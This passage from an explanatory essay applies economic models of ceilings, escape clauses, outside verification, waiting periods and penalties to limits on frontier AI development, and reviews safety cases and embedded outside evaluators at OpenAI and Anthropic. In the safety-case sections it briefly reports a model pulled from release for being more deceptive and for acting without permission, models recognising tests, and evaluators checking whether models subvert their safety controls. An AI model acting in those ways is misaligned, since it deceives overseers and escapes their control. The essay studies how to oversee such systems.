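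When it is hard to detect whether a dangerous threshold has been crossed, the best policy may not be steady either. In a climate model by Tankov (2025), the remaining carbon budget is uncertain, and measurement noise makes it hard to tell whether the tipping point has passed. The best policy in this model alternates between strong and weak periods, depending on how likely the public thinks it is that the tipping point has passed.

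### Successors who forget the record

A delay in detecting that the tipping point has been crossed can lead a decision-maker to depart from its plan, even without present bias. In Martimort and Guillouet's model, the decision-maker discounts the future in the ordinary way (β = 1). If the crossing is visible at once, the decision-maker keeps to the plan, and a cap on use would only do harm. If nobody can see the crossing, the decision-maker repeatedly wants to revise the plan and act faster than it had intended.

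The plan is inconsistent because the decision-maker recalculates from scratch at each date and considers only total past use. It ignores how long the technology has gone without a disaster, which is evidence about whether use has already passed the tipping point. Martimort and Guillouet note that the plan becomes consistent again if the decision-maker also tracks the odds of survival.

For this problem they recommend a temporary cap on the pace, and they interpret the Precautionary Principle as the same kind of limit, one that nobody can adjust for a fixed period. Their example is Switzerland's 2017 decision to ban genetically modified crops for four years. The cap is worthwhile when capability is unlikely to cross the dangerous level early, because decision-makers who think the danger is remote start too fast. It should end when the decision-maker would choose the capped pace without it,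 so that lifting it causes no sudden jump.

Guillouet and Martimort (2026) model this forgetting explicitly in *Institutional Design For Environmental Acts*. Officials take office one after another, each with the same fixed belief about whether the tipping point has already been passed. If they think this more likely than the planner does, they act too boldly because they see little left to protect, and an early cap helps if the other possible location of the tipping point is very near or very far. If they think it less likely than the planner does, the planner may prefer a minimum level of activity. Guillouet and Martimort conclude that institutions that preserve evidence when people leave, such as independent agencies with long horizons, need blunt caps less.

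These results depend on the assumption that further use does not change the risk once the tipping point has passed. That is why pessimists are bold in this model, as they are in Liski and Salanié's fatalistic case. An AI developer that thought it had already passed the danger point, and that each further step added to the harm, would slow down.

Forgetting may also do little harm. In an earlier version of *Acting in the Darkness*, Guillouet and Martimort found that decision-makers who cannot observe past actions act too cautiously, but with only minor consequences for welfare. The February 2026 version shows that a planner can even achieve the best outcome with a rule based on the total alone, if it commits to the rule in advance. On the planned path, the total shows how much time has passed, and therefore what can be inferred from having survived that long. A capability trigger could work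 in the same way if development kept to a schedule. If competition brought a developer to the trigger two years early, the capability level would no longer provide that information. The case for capping forgetful successors is therefore weaker than the case for capping biased ones, and good records would provide much of the same benefit as a cap.

### Whether learning comes from waiting or from use

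Two economic analyses of AI adoption reach different recommendations largely because they differ on how harms are discovered. Waiting is informative if time alone reveals harms, but if they appear only when people use the technology, a pause provides no information and delays their discovery.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models a technology that raises productivity in many sectors but may be open to serious misuse, with society learning about the risk over time. In their model, adoption should start slowly and then accelerate, because early restraint limits the damage if the technology turns out to be harmful. If the damage is proportional to the productivity gain, a faster-growing technology should be adopted more slowly. Firms that do not bear the full damage adopt the technology too quickly.

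Gans (2025) argued in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* that such conclusions depend on how regulators learn. If they learn from real-world use, faster adoption reveals harms sooner and gives regulators a chance to react. The argument is stronger if adoption is reversible, because a mistake then does less damage.

The stopping rule suggests where each argument applies. When harms are small and correctable, such as errors in a customer service system, trying the technology out is usually the most efficient way to learn. When the harm would be catastrophic, the only sure way to learn from use where the danger lies is to cause the catastrophe. If the harm would take a long time to appear, developers have a further reason to wait, because evidence about the steps they have already taken keeps arriving during a pause.

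### Several developers and one danger point

When several developers share the risk, each may take a further step in capability because it bears only part of the loss. *Threatening Thresholds?* (Diekert, 2017) studies users of a common resource that collapses if their total use exceeds an unknown threshold. If the level of use they know to be safe is valuable enough, fear of collapse can keep them all at that level, and the outcome is as good as a single planner could achieve. If the safe level is worth little, they experiment with higher use, and if it is worth very little, they use up the resource at once.

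Barrett and Dannenberg found in experiments that people cooperate much less when they don't know what level is safe. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), they asked groups of ten people to contribute chips to a common pool. In one version, everyone lost €15 if the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, and groups usually reached the target. Groups cooperated about as well when the loss could be anywhere from €10 to €20. But when the target could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, cooperation collapsed.

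Beyond the first 100 chips, each chip cost a player €1. If everyone knows that the target is 150 and the group is one chip short, one more chip saves the player who contributes it €15. If the target is equally likely to be any of 100 values, the same chip reduces the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to that player and €1.50 to the group.

In *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg narrowed the range and found that groups nearly always fell short above a certain width but often succeeded below it. By the arithmetic above, a chip starts to pay for itself when the range is narrower than about 15 chips. Reducing uncertainty may therefore achieve nothing if the range remains too wide.

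These games test collective action, not present bias. The players did not have to keep their own earlier promises, and nobody wrote a rule for them. But the results confirm in a different setting that, as under the stopping rule, people who bear only part of a loss can still stop in time if they know where the danger begins.

Liski and Salanié's working paper gives a hopeful two-country example, in which one country's commitment to stop emitting can lead the other to stop too. In most shared-resource problems, such a commitment would encourage the other to take more.

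### Limits that move with the evidence

A limit does not restrain a developer at all if reaching it safely is enough to raise it. Suppose that in the original example the rule-writer starts with a ceiling of 60 and agrees to raise it by 4 steps whenever the developer has reached it safely. The first increase carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, the second 11% and the third 12.5%. After three increases the developer is at 72, where it wanted to stop all along, and has run the full 30% risk. Each increase followed a clean record, but the rule-writer had already allowed for that record when setting the original ceiling.

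Other evidence may justify an increase, and economists have studied several rules that respond to it. Amador et al. and Athey et al. found that when each period's news is independent of the last, the same simple limit is best every period. But the danger point moves slowly if at all, so a developer with reassuring evidence this year will probably have it next year too.

Halac and Yared (2014), in *Fiscal Rules and Discretion under Persistent Shocks*, studied a government that is tempted to spend and has persistent private information about how much spending is needed. Because this information persists, the best rule depends on history. Discipline weakens after a high need for spending and is restored after a low one. After a run of high needs, the rule can leave the government with as much debt as it can carry.

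The threat of looser rules for future governments can deter today's government from exaggerating its spending needs. Present bias affects only current decisions, so today's government doesn't want its successors to overspend. Once it has made its choice, however, the threat can no longer influence that choice, and the rule-writer would rather restore discipline. The best rule in advance is therefore one that the rule-writer will later want to change. For AI, the equivalent would be a regulator that discouraged exaggerated safety claims by threatening to relax the limits on the developer's future models, and it's hard to imagine anyone carrying out that threat.

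Yared (2012), in *Policy Discretion under Persistent Shocks*, considered which rules would survive the temptation to renegotiate. The best of these is a spending limit that depends on the current state, although the best rule under full commitment isn't a spending limit. The state-dependent limit is still a commitment because the government cannot exceed it, but it requires less of the rule-writer, who never has to enforce a punishment it regrets.

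Guo (2016), in *Dynamic Delegation of Experimentation*, studied an agent who tries out a project that may or may not produce successes, and who privately knows how promising it was at the start. The agent values successes more than the principal does and so wants to experiment for longer than the principal would like. The principal's best rule is to start from an agreed estimate of the project's prospects, update it as both sides see successes or failures, and end the experiment when the estimate falls to a cut-off. The time limit therefore moves with the evidence, and the principal has no wish to change the rule later. Pessimistic agents choose to stop earlier, so the rule restrains only the optimistic ones.

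Guo's limit remains a commitment because the principal fixes the updating formula in advance and applies it to results that both sides can see. The agent's own confidence doesn't affect the limit. The rule carries over to AI only in part, because a project's lack of successes gives a gradual warning, while a catastrophe gives none until it is too late. Near misses or the results of agreed tests might provide that warning instead, if they are informative about the danger point.

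In *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), Koh and Sanguanmoo asked what a regulator should do if it doesn't know how the developer will learn. They looked for the rule with the best guarantee across all possible learning processes. That rule lets the developer continue without a tax on additional development up to a hard quota, where development must stop. Without the quota, the developer could receive a stream of weakly encouraging news, each piece just enough to justify continuing, and the regulator's losses could grow without bound. The three increases from 60 to 72 followed a similar pattern, though the only encouragement there was survival.

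If the regulator also learns, Koh and Sanguanmoo let the quota change with what the regulator knows. The developer remains bound, because its own optimism cannot raise the quota. But somebody also has to bind the regulator, which may come under pressure from industry or worry that another country will get ahead.

A moving limit can therefore be as firm as a fixed one if the rule-writer decides in advance which evidence will move it, and whoever decides whether to continue cannot produce that evidence just because they want to. OpenAI has proposed limits that evolve as the science improves, and their firmness would depend on meeting both conditions. An increase based on the developer's own interpretation of its test results fails the second condition unless someone outside the company checks that interpretation first.

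## Escape clauses, outside verification and waiting periods

An outside check can make the decider's private evidence verifiable, but checks are expensive because experts need time and access, and the developer may have to hold a model back while they work. Halac and Yared (2020), in *Commitment versus Flexibility with Costly Verification*, worked out which rule is best when the rule-writer can pay for such checks.

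The setting is like the savings model, except that the rule-writer can find out what the decider knows, at a cost. If the cost is low enough, the best rule is a ceiling with an escape clause. The decider chooses freely below the ceiling. If it wants to go far enough above the ceiling, it can request a check, and then gets the action the rule-writer considers right for the evidence.

This example returns to the capability model, with M equally likely to be anywhere from 1,000 to 4,000, a β of 0.69 and a ceiling of 28.9. If M is 4,000, the ideal capability is 40, and raising the ceiling to 40 increases the rule-writer's payoff by 0.048, about as much as 5% more capability at no extra risk. The gain is about 0.017 if M is 3,500, and less than 0.001 if M is 3,000. At this ceiling, a check that reduces the payoff by more than 0.048 is therefore never worthwhile, and one that reduces it by less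 is worthwhile only when the evidence is very reassuring.

The developer would ask for checks too often. With M at 4,000, it values the move to 40 at 0.13, nearly three times as much as the rule-writer does, because it counts only part of the added risk. Charging it the cost of the check would not deter enough requests. The rule-writer has to limit requests another way, such as by accepting only applications for a capability well above the ceiling. If a check costs 0.01, the minimum capability a developer can apply for should be about 33.

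### Why cheap checks lower the ceiling

An escape clause loses most of its value when added to the old ceiling. Even if checks were free, it would reduce the average shortfall only from 0.039 to 0.032, because a developer that overshoots while still below the ceiling never needs to use the clause.

The rule-writer should therefore lower the ceiling as well. Without checks, a low ceiling holds back developers with good evidence, but an escape clause lets them prove their case. The table gives the best ceiling for each cost, assuming that the check reveals M exactly.

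| Cost of a check | Best ceiling | Share of cases checked | Average shortfall, including the cost of checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 or more | 28.9 | none | 0.039 |
| 0.04 | 13.9 | 71% | 0.033 |
| 0.02 | 12.5 | 82% | 0.018 |
| 0.01 | 11.6 | 88% | 0.009 |
| 0 | 10 | all | 0 |

The drop from 28.9 to 13.9 is sudden because the model spreads M evenly, and a different distribution could make it more gradual. But the result still shows how a cheap check can change which kind of rule is best. The developer no longer has much free choice and usually gets permission to go further by showing its evidence.

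A low ceiling makes the rule depend heavily on the checker. If the ceiling is 11.6 and the checker approves every request, the rule amounts to full flexibility plus the cost of the checks, with an average shortfall of 0.086. If the checker is too short-staffed to approve any application, the shortfall is 0.23. Both are much worse than the 0.039 under a plain ceiling of 28.9. If automatic approval is the only possible failure, the low ceiling is the better choice only when the rule-writer is at least 62% confident in the checker.

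### Checking only the middle

Halac and Yared found that when checks are more expensive, the best rule may require them only for middle-range actions. The decider can choose freely among low and high actions but has to prove its case for anything in between.

Suppose M is usually either 1,000 or 4,000 and only occasionally 1,500, so the ideal levels are 10, 40 and 15 respectively. β is still 0.69. A developer with M at 1,000 would like to claim that M is 1,500 and go to 15 but, as under the two-level rule, would not go to 40. The rule-writer can therefore permit 10 and 40 freely and require a check only for 15. Every developer then ends up at the right level, and the rule-writer pays for a check only in the rare case that M is 1,500. A ceiling of 10 with an escape clause would achieve the same levels, but the rule-writer would also pay for a check whenever M is 4,000.

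In this example, checking only the middle is best even if checks are cheap. That changes if M can take any value, because some developers will then have evidence just above the range that the rule-writer checks. The level allowed without a check above that range has to be far too high for these developers, or those inside the range would skip the check and take it. If checks are cheap, the rule-writer does better to check these developers too, and the same reasoning extends the checks all the way to the top.

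Halac and Yared show that the ordinary escape clause is best, whatever checking costs, if the rule-writer can't commit to outcomes that are inefficient given the decision to check and what the check finds. This seems the more realistic case for AI, because a regulator that discovers a developer could safely go further will probably be under pressure to let it.

Even the ordinary escape clause requires some commitment. *Costly Verification in Collective Decisions* (2019) notes that if the checks work, nobody lies, so the principal never catches anybody. The principal still has to keep checking, because people would start to lie if it stopped. A regulator whose checks had found no exaggerated safety claims for several years might have trouble defending its budget, even though the checks had prevented them.

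### Overrides without a check

Some rules allow exceptions without requiring proof. Susanne Lohmann's *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992) studied a government that appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does, but keeps the right to override the banker if it accepts a penalty. In normal times, the penalty deters the government and the banker acts independently. In extreme times, the banker gives the government enough of what it wants to avoid an override, so the right to override affects policy even though the government never uses it.

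In the capability model, this might mean a very cautious regulator who wants to hold every developer to 28.9, and a government with a β of 0.69 that can overrule the regulator but loses 0.1 by doing so. If M is 3,000, the government would gain only 0.07 from overruling, less than it would lose, so it accepts 28.9. If M is 4,000, it would gain 0.19, so the regulator raises the limit to about 35.6, just enough that overruling is no longer worthwhile. This limit is much closer to the ideal of 40 and reduces the shortfall from 0.048 to 0.007.

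The arrangement works only if the regulator can also see M, because otherwise it wouldn't know when to give way. Lohmann's override therefore deals with a regulator who is too strict, but the rule-writer still needs another way to obtain the developer's evidence.

Coate and Milton, in *Optimal Fiscal Limits with Overrides* (2019), considered a different kind of exception, granted by the person the limit is meant to protect. A voter sets a spending limit before knowing how much spending will be needed, and a politician who may favor too much spending can exceed it if the voter approves.

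How well approval works depends on who makes the proposal. Suppose a developer with M at 4,000 asks permission to exceed a ceiling of 28.9, and the approver knows M but can only say yes or no. The approver will accept any higher level up to almost 54, because it prefers all of these to staying at 28.9. The developer therefore asks for almost 54, and the approver gains almost nothing from its power to refuse.

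Lowering the ceiling makes this worse. With a ceiling of 21.6, refusal is so bad for the approver that it would accept 57.7, the level the developer would choose if there were no rule. But under Halac and Yared's escape clause, a successful check leads to the rule-writer's ideal level of 40. An AI regulator that can set the terms of an approval can therefore reasonably set a much lower ceiling than one that has to accept or reject a finished model.

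Clauses that excuse a developer from its commitment when its rivals go ahead depend on what competitors do, not on evidence about the level of capability that is dangerous.

### Safety cases

The closest equivalent to an escape clause in AI development is a requirement to produce a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The developer then bears the burden of proof, as does a decider who wants to exceed the ceiling.

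In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed applying something similar before deployment. OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. Ideally, the documentation would be as rigorous as a safety case. OpenAI called that standard an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that matching the rigor of aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

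*How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, in The Indian Express, reports that the guidelines include keeping records of AI agents' actions that nobody can later edit, setting thresholds that block training if models too often recognize that they are being tested, and automatically pausing a run if monitoring detects dangerous behavior. These measures would make the evidence easier for an outsider to check. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not later use of a model inside or outside the company.

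By November, OpenAI required one safety review before a model could move from research to internal use and another before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says its Safety Advisory Group may review the decisions and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. Both bodies belong to the organization that wants to proceed, so neither is an outside check, although the board committee may well be less impatient than the managers of a training run.

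Internal review can stop a release. OpenAI cancelled the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after finding that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. But Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the decision as part of the normal course of business, since the model would not have been good for users. The company's commercial interest and the public's interest in safety both favored cancelling, so this case isn't evidence of how the review would go when the two conflict, which is when a rule is needed.

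*The Limits of Verifiability* finds that tying claims to evidence makes them more credible but prevents people from conveying knowledge that their evidence doesn't reflect. This improves communication when the two sides' aims differ enough, but hinders it when their aims are close. For example, an engineer's unease about a model may be valuable to a colleague but useless in a safety case. Regulators would mainly rely on safety cases when a developer's aims differ from theirs, so it still seems worth requiring evidence, while also giving people another way to share what they can't prove.

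### Evaluators inside the companies

Someone outside the company has to be able to test a safety case against the underlying records. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". They would verify that the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents and help assess models during and after training. Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

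In October, Anthropic began giving employee-level access to six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, they have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture.

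Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories defined in advance. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed. These statements give readers some idea of how much is missing.

METR is the only organization with this level of access. Anthropic has two lower tiers, and evaluators in the lowest one do narrow reviews and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. The outside reviewer for the area where mistakes might kill the most people therefore has the fewest rights, although Anthropic has said it will consider expanding them.

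OpenAI announced narrower arrangements in November. The company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months examining whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' safety controls. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will examine the quality of the company's alignment tests. Goodfire will study how models work internally, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

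Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that their access is nothing like an employee's. The pilots are short, the assessors can't read the company's internal messages on Slack, and OpenAI limits which employees they can talk to. None of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which was the first task on Amodei's list. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote to its announcement that METR had proposed a broader survey. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired said that the company was retreating from Altman's pledge.

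The publication rules are also tighter in one respect, because Apollo Research can't publish information based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. These terms protect OpenAI against rumors, but they also exclude informal knowledge that an embedded evaluator is best placed to collect.

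### Whether the checkers can say no

An escape clause works only if the checker is willing to refuse and a refusal keeps the ceiling in place. Anthropic and OpenAI have made more progress on giving checkers access than on either condition.

Both companies choose their own evaluators. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic agreed in September to pay the consulting firm Accenture to embed evaluators, while saying that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. But an evaluator without equity can still hope for the next contract, which it may not get if it has refused too often.

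In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is too close to Anthropic and has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

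This problem is hard to avoid because so few qualified people work outside the companies. A rule-writer may have to choose between a checker who understands the evidence and one who has no connection with the developer. METR works inside Anthropic, but so far it doesn't seem to have been silenced. In November it published the worrying finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI.

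The companies have described an arrangement that would let outside verifiers inspect their work and publish findings, but not stop a training run or a release. Amodei compared it to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside the largest banks, but bank supervisors have legal authority. If METR found a model too dangerous to deploy, Anthropic could disagree and deploy it anyway, with some damage to its reputation.

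Publication may be enough to deter a developer that cares about the consequences. In the model, though, it makes M partly visible, but nothing depends on M. To turn this into an escape clause, a developer would have to commit to staying below a stated ceiling unless the evaluator agreed it could go further. Neither company's embedded evaluators have that role.

Legislation could supply the missing authority. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed a law that would require measures including risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators. Mowshowitz supports the idea but doubts that the audits would have any force unless the law settles who decides whether a risk report is good enough. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to create a joint standards body by early 2027. It might give evaluators common standards, but it would share at least some of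 the companies' bias because they would be setting it up.

### Choosing before the benefit arrives

Verification lets outsiders check the decider's private evidence. Another approach leaves the evidence private but removes the temptation by making the decider choose before any of the benefit arrives.

As with the massages, β cancels out when the gain and the loss are both in the future. In the first pause example, a developer that decides on the day compares an immediate 6 with a discounted 5 and continues. If it must decide one period ahead, it compares 3 with 5 and pauses.

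The same change would solve the problem in the capability model without a ceiling or a check. A decider who chooses in advance uses all its private evidence and picks M/100, as the rule-writer would. The delay causes some loss, but the arrangement is still better than the best plain ceiling if that loss is less than 0.039, or about 4% of capability.

In this model, a waiting period helps only if it comes between the decision and the benefit. Merely postponing the decision does nothing, however long the wait. Two conditions make this hard to arrange. The decider must already have the evidence when it chooses, since anything it learns during the wait comes too late. The choice must also be binding, because if the developer can reconsider when the wait is over, the benefit is immediate again and so is the temptation.

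The waiting period also has to be long enough that the benefit falls outside what the decider regards as the present. An hour may be enough for someone choosing a massage, but two weeks is probably too short for a company worried about this quarter's revenue.

None of this helps if the decider's preferences differ from the rule-writer's. If a developer's β is 0.5 because it would bear only half the harm, β reduces only the harm, at every date. The developer compares 6 with 5 whether it chooses today or a year ahead. Choosing ahead also makes no difference to a government that values public services more than its citizens do.

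Most developers probably have both problems. Suppose a β of 0.69 is the product of 0.8 for impatience and 0.86 for harm that falls on others. An effective waiting period would remove the impatience and leave a β of 0.86. The rule-writer would still want a ceiling, but could raise it from 28.9 to 34.8.

Waiting may also work in a way the model leaves out. *Waiting to Choose* (Imas, Kuhn and Mironova, 2022) reports several experiments, including a field experiment in the Democratic Republic of Congo, in which some people had to wait between learning their options and choosing. Those people made substantially more patient choices.

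This kind of wait should have no effect according to the arithmetic of β. Imas and colleagues attribute the result to deliberation, since the wait gives people time to think about the options before they can act on them. The result is encouraging evidence for cooling-off periods, but it comes from individuals making personal choices. An AI company has usually been thinking about its next model for months, so two more weeks may not change much.

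### Anthropic's 14-day wait

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic, which was also delaying the training of its next model, announced a waiting period that applies only to itself. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model for research aimed at improving future models' capabilities. Business Standard describes the wait as experimental.

According to CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, the wait is meant to act as a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves its own capabilities and then uses the gains to improve itself further. This purpose is unrelated to present bias, since the wait would limit how quickly one generation can contribute to the next even if Anthropic had no such bias.

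A waiting period is more like the limits on pace that Martimort and Guillouet studied than like a ceiling, because it slows development without stopping it at any level of capability. This means nobody has to estimate where the danger point is. But a waiting period only delays a developer from reaching that point, and offers no protection afterward.

If a company trained a new frontier model every 90 days, a 14-day wait would keep each one out of capability research for about a sixth of its time as the newest model. Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. A wait of that length would cover between two-thirds and all of the model's time as the newest. He said that Anthropic may lengthen the wait, and that even a short one prevents a new model from starting work on its successor immediately.

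The wait could be more useful if it were combined with an outside check. Embedded evaluators could use the fourteen days to examine the new model before it contributed to the next one, and a rule could extend the wait until they were satisfied. But Business Standard notes that there is no common method for deciding whether a model can safely help to train its successor. Without one, evaluators would find it hard to justify either ending or extending the wait.

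## Penalties and limits that cannot be fully enforced

A government can overspend its own limit, and an AI company with enough chips can train a model that its own policy forbids. So far, we have assumed that the decider cannot exceed a ceiling without permission. Amador and colleagues likewise assumed that the rule-writer can remove options outright, as a bank does when it refuses withdrawals before a certain date.

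Halac and Yared (2022), in *Fiscal Rules and Discretion under Limited Enforcement*, worked out the best rule for a decider who can always break the limit. The rule-writer can only announce in advance what penalty will follow each choice. Penalties have a maximum size, and any penalty hurts the rule-writer as well as the decider. For example, if a regulator stops a company from selling its models, the company's customers lose access to them.

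In the capability model, a penalty P changes the payoffs to

- rule-writer: ln x − 100x/M − P
- decider: ln x − β(100x/M + P)

The penalty P arrives later, so the decider discounts it by β along with the expected harm. With β at 0.69 and M between 1,000 and 4,000, the best ceiling was 28.9. The decider most tempted to break it has M at 4,000 and would like to go to 57.7, a move it values at 0.19. To stop this decider, βP must be at least 0.19, so P must be at least 0.28, which is as bad as losing about a quarter of the capability. An immediate penalty would only have to be 0.19. Investigations and lawsuits take years, so they are a poor way to deter an impatient decider.

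### Why the penalty should be all or nothing

Matching the penalty to the size of the breach works well if the penalty is a fee that the developer pays to the public, because then nothing is wasted. With β at 0.69, a fee that rises by 0.31 for each doubling of capability above 10 exactly offsets the bias. The developer then chooses M/100, the rule-writer's ideal, whatever evidence it has. Halac and Yared note that graduated penalties could also achieve the ideal outcome in their model if they hurt only the government.

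*Optimal Illiquidity*, Beshears and colleagues' study of retirement accounts, models fees of this kind. When all households have the same β, the best penalty is about 1 − β, or 31% if β is 0.69, and the government shares the proceeds among all households. When households differ in bias, the most biased ones keep withdrawing and paying the penalty, and the rebates pass their money to everyone else. This is one reason the best system then relies on a locked account instead.

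If nobody receives the fee, it is a form of money burning. The same schedule would still lead every developer to choose the ideal capability, but the wasted fees would average 0.38, about five times the shortfall with no rule.

Halac and Yared prove that when penalties hurt both sides, the best rule imposes either no penalty or the largest one available. The argument uses the expression G from the savings model, which has to rise for a plain minimum to be best. Suppose that over some range of evidence the rule imposes partial penalties that grow with the amount borrowed. If G rises over that range, the rule-writer gains by pushing the choices closer together. If G falls, the rule-writer gains by forbidding the middle of the range, so that deciders move to one end or the other. Partial penalties are therefore never best unless G happens to be exactly flat. (The proof assumes that borrowing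 never reaches its upper or lower bound. Ambrus and Egorov's examples, in which the decider saves nothing, fall outside it.)

For AI, this suggests treating fines differently from sanctions that destroy something useful. A regulator can scale a fine to the offense, because a fine only transfers money. A threat to shut down a model that customers depend on should be severe enough to deter most breaches, so that the regulator seldom has to carry it out.

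### How weak penalties loosen the limit

If the maximum penalty is too small to enforce the ideal limit, the rule-writer can loosen the limit until even the most tempted decider prefers to obey. With a maximum penalty of 0.1 in the capability model, the tightest ceiling that nobody breaks is 38.8. The table gives the figures for other penalties.

| Maximum penalty | Tightest ceiling nobody breaks | Share of cases held back | Average shortfall |
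|---|---|---|---|
| 0.28 or more | 28.9 | 67% | 0.039 |
| 0.2 | 32.4 | 58% | 0.041 |
| 0.1 | 38.8 | 44% | 0.052 |
| 0.05 | 43.8 | 32% | 0.062 |
| 0 | 57.7 | none | 0.076 |

(With a penalty above 0.28, the rule-writer could enforce a ceiling lower than 28.9 but wouldn't want to.)

A modest penalty is well worth having, provided that the rule-writer sets the ceiling to match it. A penalty of 0.1 achieves about two-thirds of what perfect enforcement would, and doubling it to 0.2 raises this to more than nine-tenths.

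If the rule-writer ignores how weak the penalty is, the result can be worse than having no rule. For example, if it keeps the ceiling at 28.9 when the maximum penalty is only 0.1, deciders with M above about 2,970 break the ceiling. This happens in about a third of cases, and each decider then goes as far as it would have without a rule. The rule-writer bears both the overshoot and the penalty. The average shortfall is 0.092, compared with 0.076 under no rule and 0.052 under the looser ceiling of 38.8.

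Without a penalty, a ceiling of 28.9 has no effect in the model, and a ceiling of 10 would have none either. A ceiling of 38.8 with a penalty of 0.1 restrains the developer more than a ceiling of 10 with no penalty. To judge how strict a developer's policy is, we therefore need to know both the stated capability level and what the developer would lose by passing it.

The tightest ceiling that a given penalty can enforce in every case depends on the most reassuring evidence that could arrive, because a decider with that evidence has the most to gain from a breach. If M could be as high as 5,000, a penalty of 0.1 could not enforce a ceiling below 48.5, even if values above 4,000 were extremely unlikely. Insisting on a limit that holds in every case therefore means accepting a looser limit for the same penalty.

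### When to accept breaches

The alternative is to set a tighter limit and let decision-makers with extreme evidence break it and accept the penalty. Halac and Yared find that this is best only if penalties are weak and extreme cases are rare enough.

In the fiscal model, whether the rule-writer should allow breaches depends on G. The rule-writer can start with the tightest limit that every government would obey and average G over all types from the lowest one that limit holds back to the highest possible type. If the average is no greater than G at the top, the rule-writer should keep that limit, and no government will breach it. If the average is greater, a tighter limit that some governments breach is better. This can happen only if G falls near the top, which requires the likelihood of high needs to drop steeply. With β at 0.69 and a fixed maximum penalty, the likelihood has to drop by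 more than about 4% for each 1% rise in need.

When M is evenly spread between 1,000 and 4,000, accepting breaches is never worthwhile in the capability model, because the extreme cases are as common as any others. If instead M has a 2% chance of lying between 4,000 and 8,000, and the maximum penalty is 0.28, a ceiling that nobody breaks would have to be 57.7, which has no effect in the other 98% of cases. A ceiling of 28.9 holds in those cases, but developers break it in the remaining 2%. The average shortfall, including penalties, is 0.045 with the tighter ceiling and 0.075 with the looser one. The looser ceiling is better only if the chance of such high values exceeds about 10%.

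So a breach does not by itself show that the limit was badly designed. Halac and Yared point out that their rule also works like an escape clause, since a government with a great enough need can exceed the limit and accept a known penalty. They compare it to the Swiss debt brake, a budget rule that permits exceptions but requires costly corrections later. Such a clause needs no outside checker because the decider's willingness to accept a heavy penalty is evidence of need, although a very biased decider might accept the penalty too.

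If the maximum penalty rises, the best limit becomes tighter and fewer governments break it. A country that sets up a stronger enforcement body should therefore tighten its limits at the same time, or it will lose part of the benefit. Countries with weak enforcement should set looser limits and still expect more breaches.

The effect of more uncertainty depends on whether the rule allows for breaches. If it doesn't, a wider range of possible needs forces the rule-writer to loosen the limit so that governments with the most extreme needs still obey. If it does, Halac and Yared find that widening the range can justify a tighter limit. In their example, the wider range makes moderately high needs less likely and adds rare, even higher ones. Tightening the limit then pushes fewer additional governments into a breach, so total penalties rise less. The best limit is therefore tighter, and governments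 break it over a wider range of needs.

### How often governments keep to their limits

In 2015, 92 countries had fiscal limits, up from seven in 1990. Governments comply with these limits only about half the time, according to International Monetary Fund figures that Halac and Yared cite. Breaches are more common where legal and political institutions are weak, where the limits are strict, and after bad news about the budget.

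That pattern matches the theory's prediction, but it doesn't show that the limits are well chosen. A limit that is too strict for its penalty would also produce many breaches, mostly after bad news. The compliance rate also counts a government that would have stayed within the limit anyway as a success, and it doesn't measure the size of each breach. Halac and Yared cite other research in which fiscal rules did deter excessive borrowing, so the rules seem to have some effect even though governments often break them.

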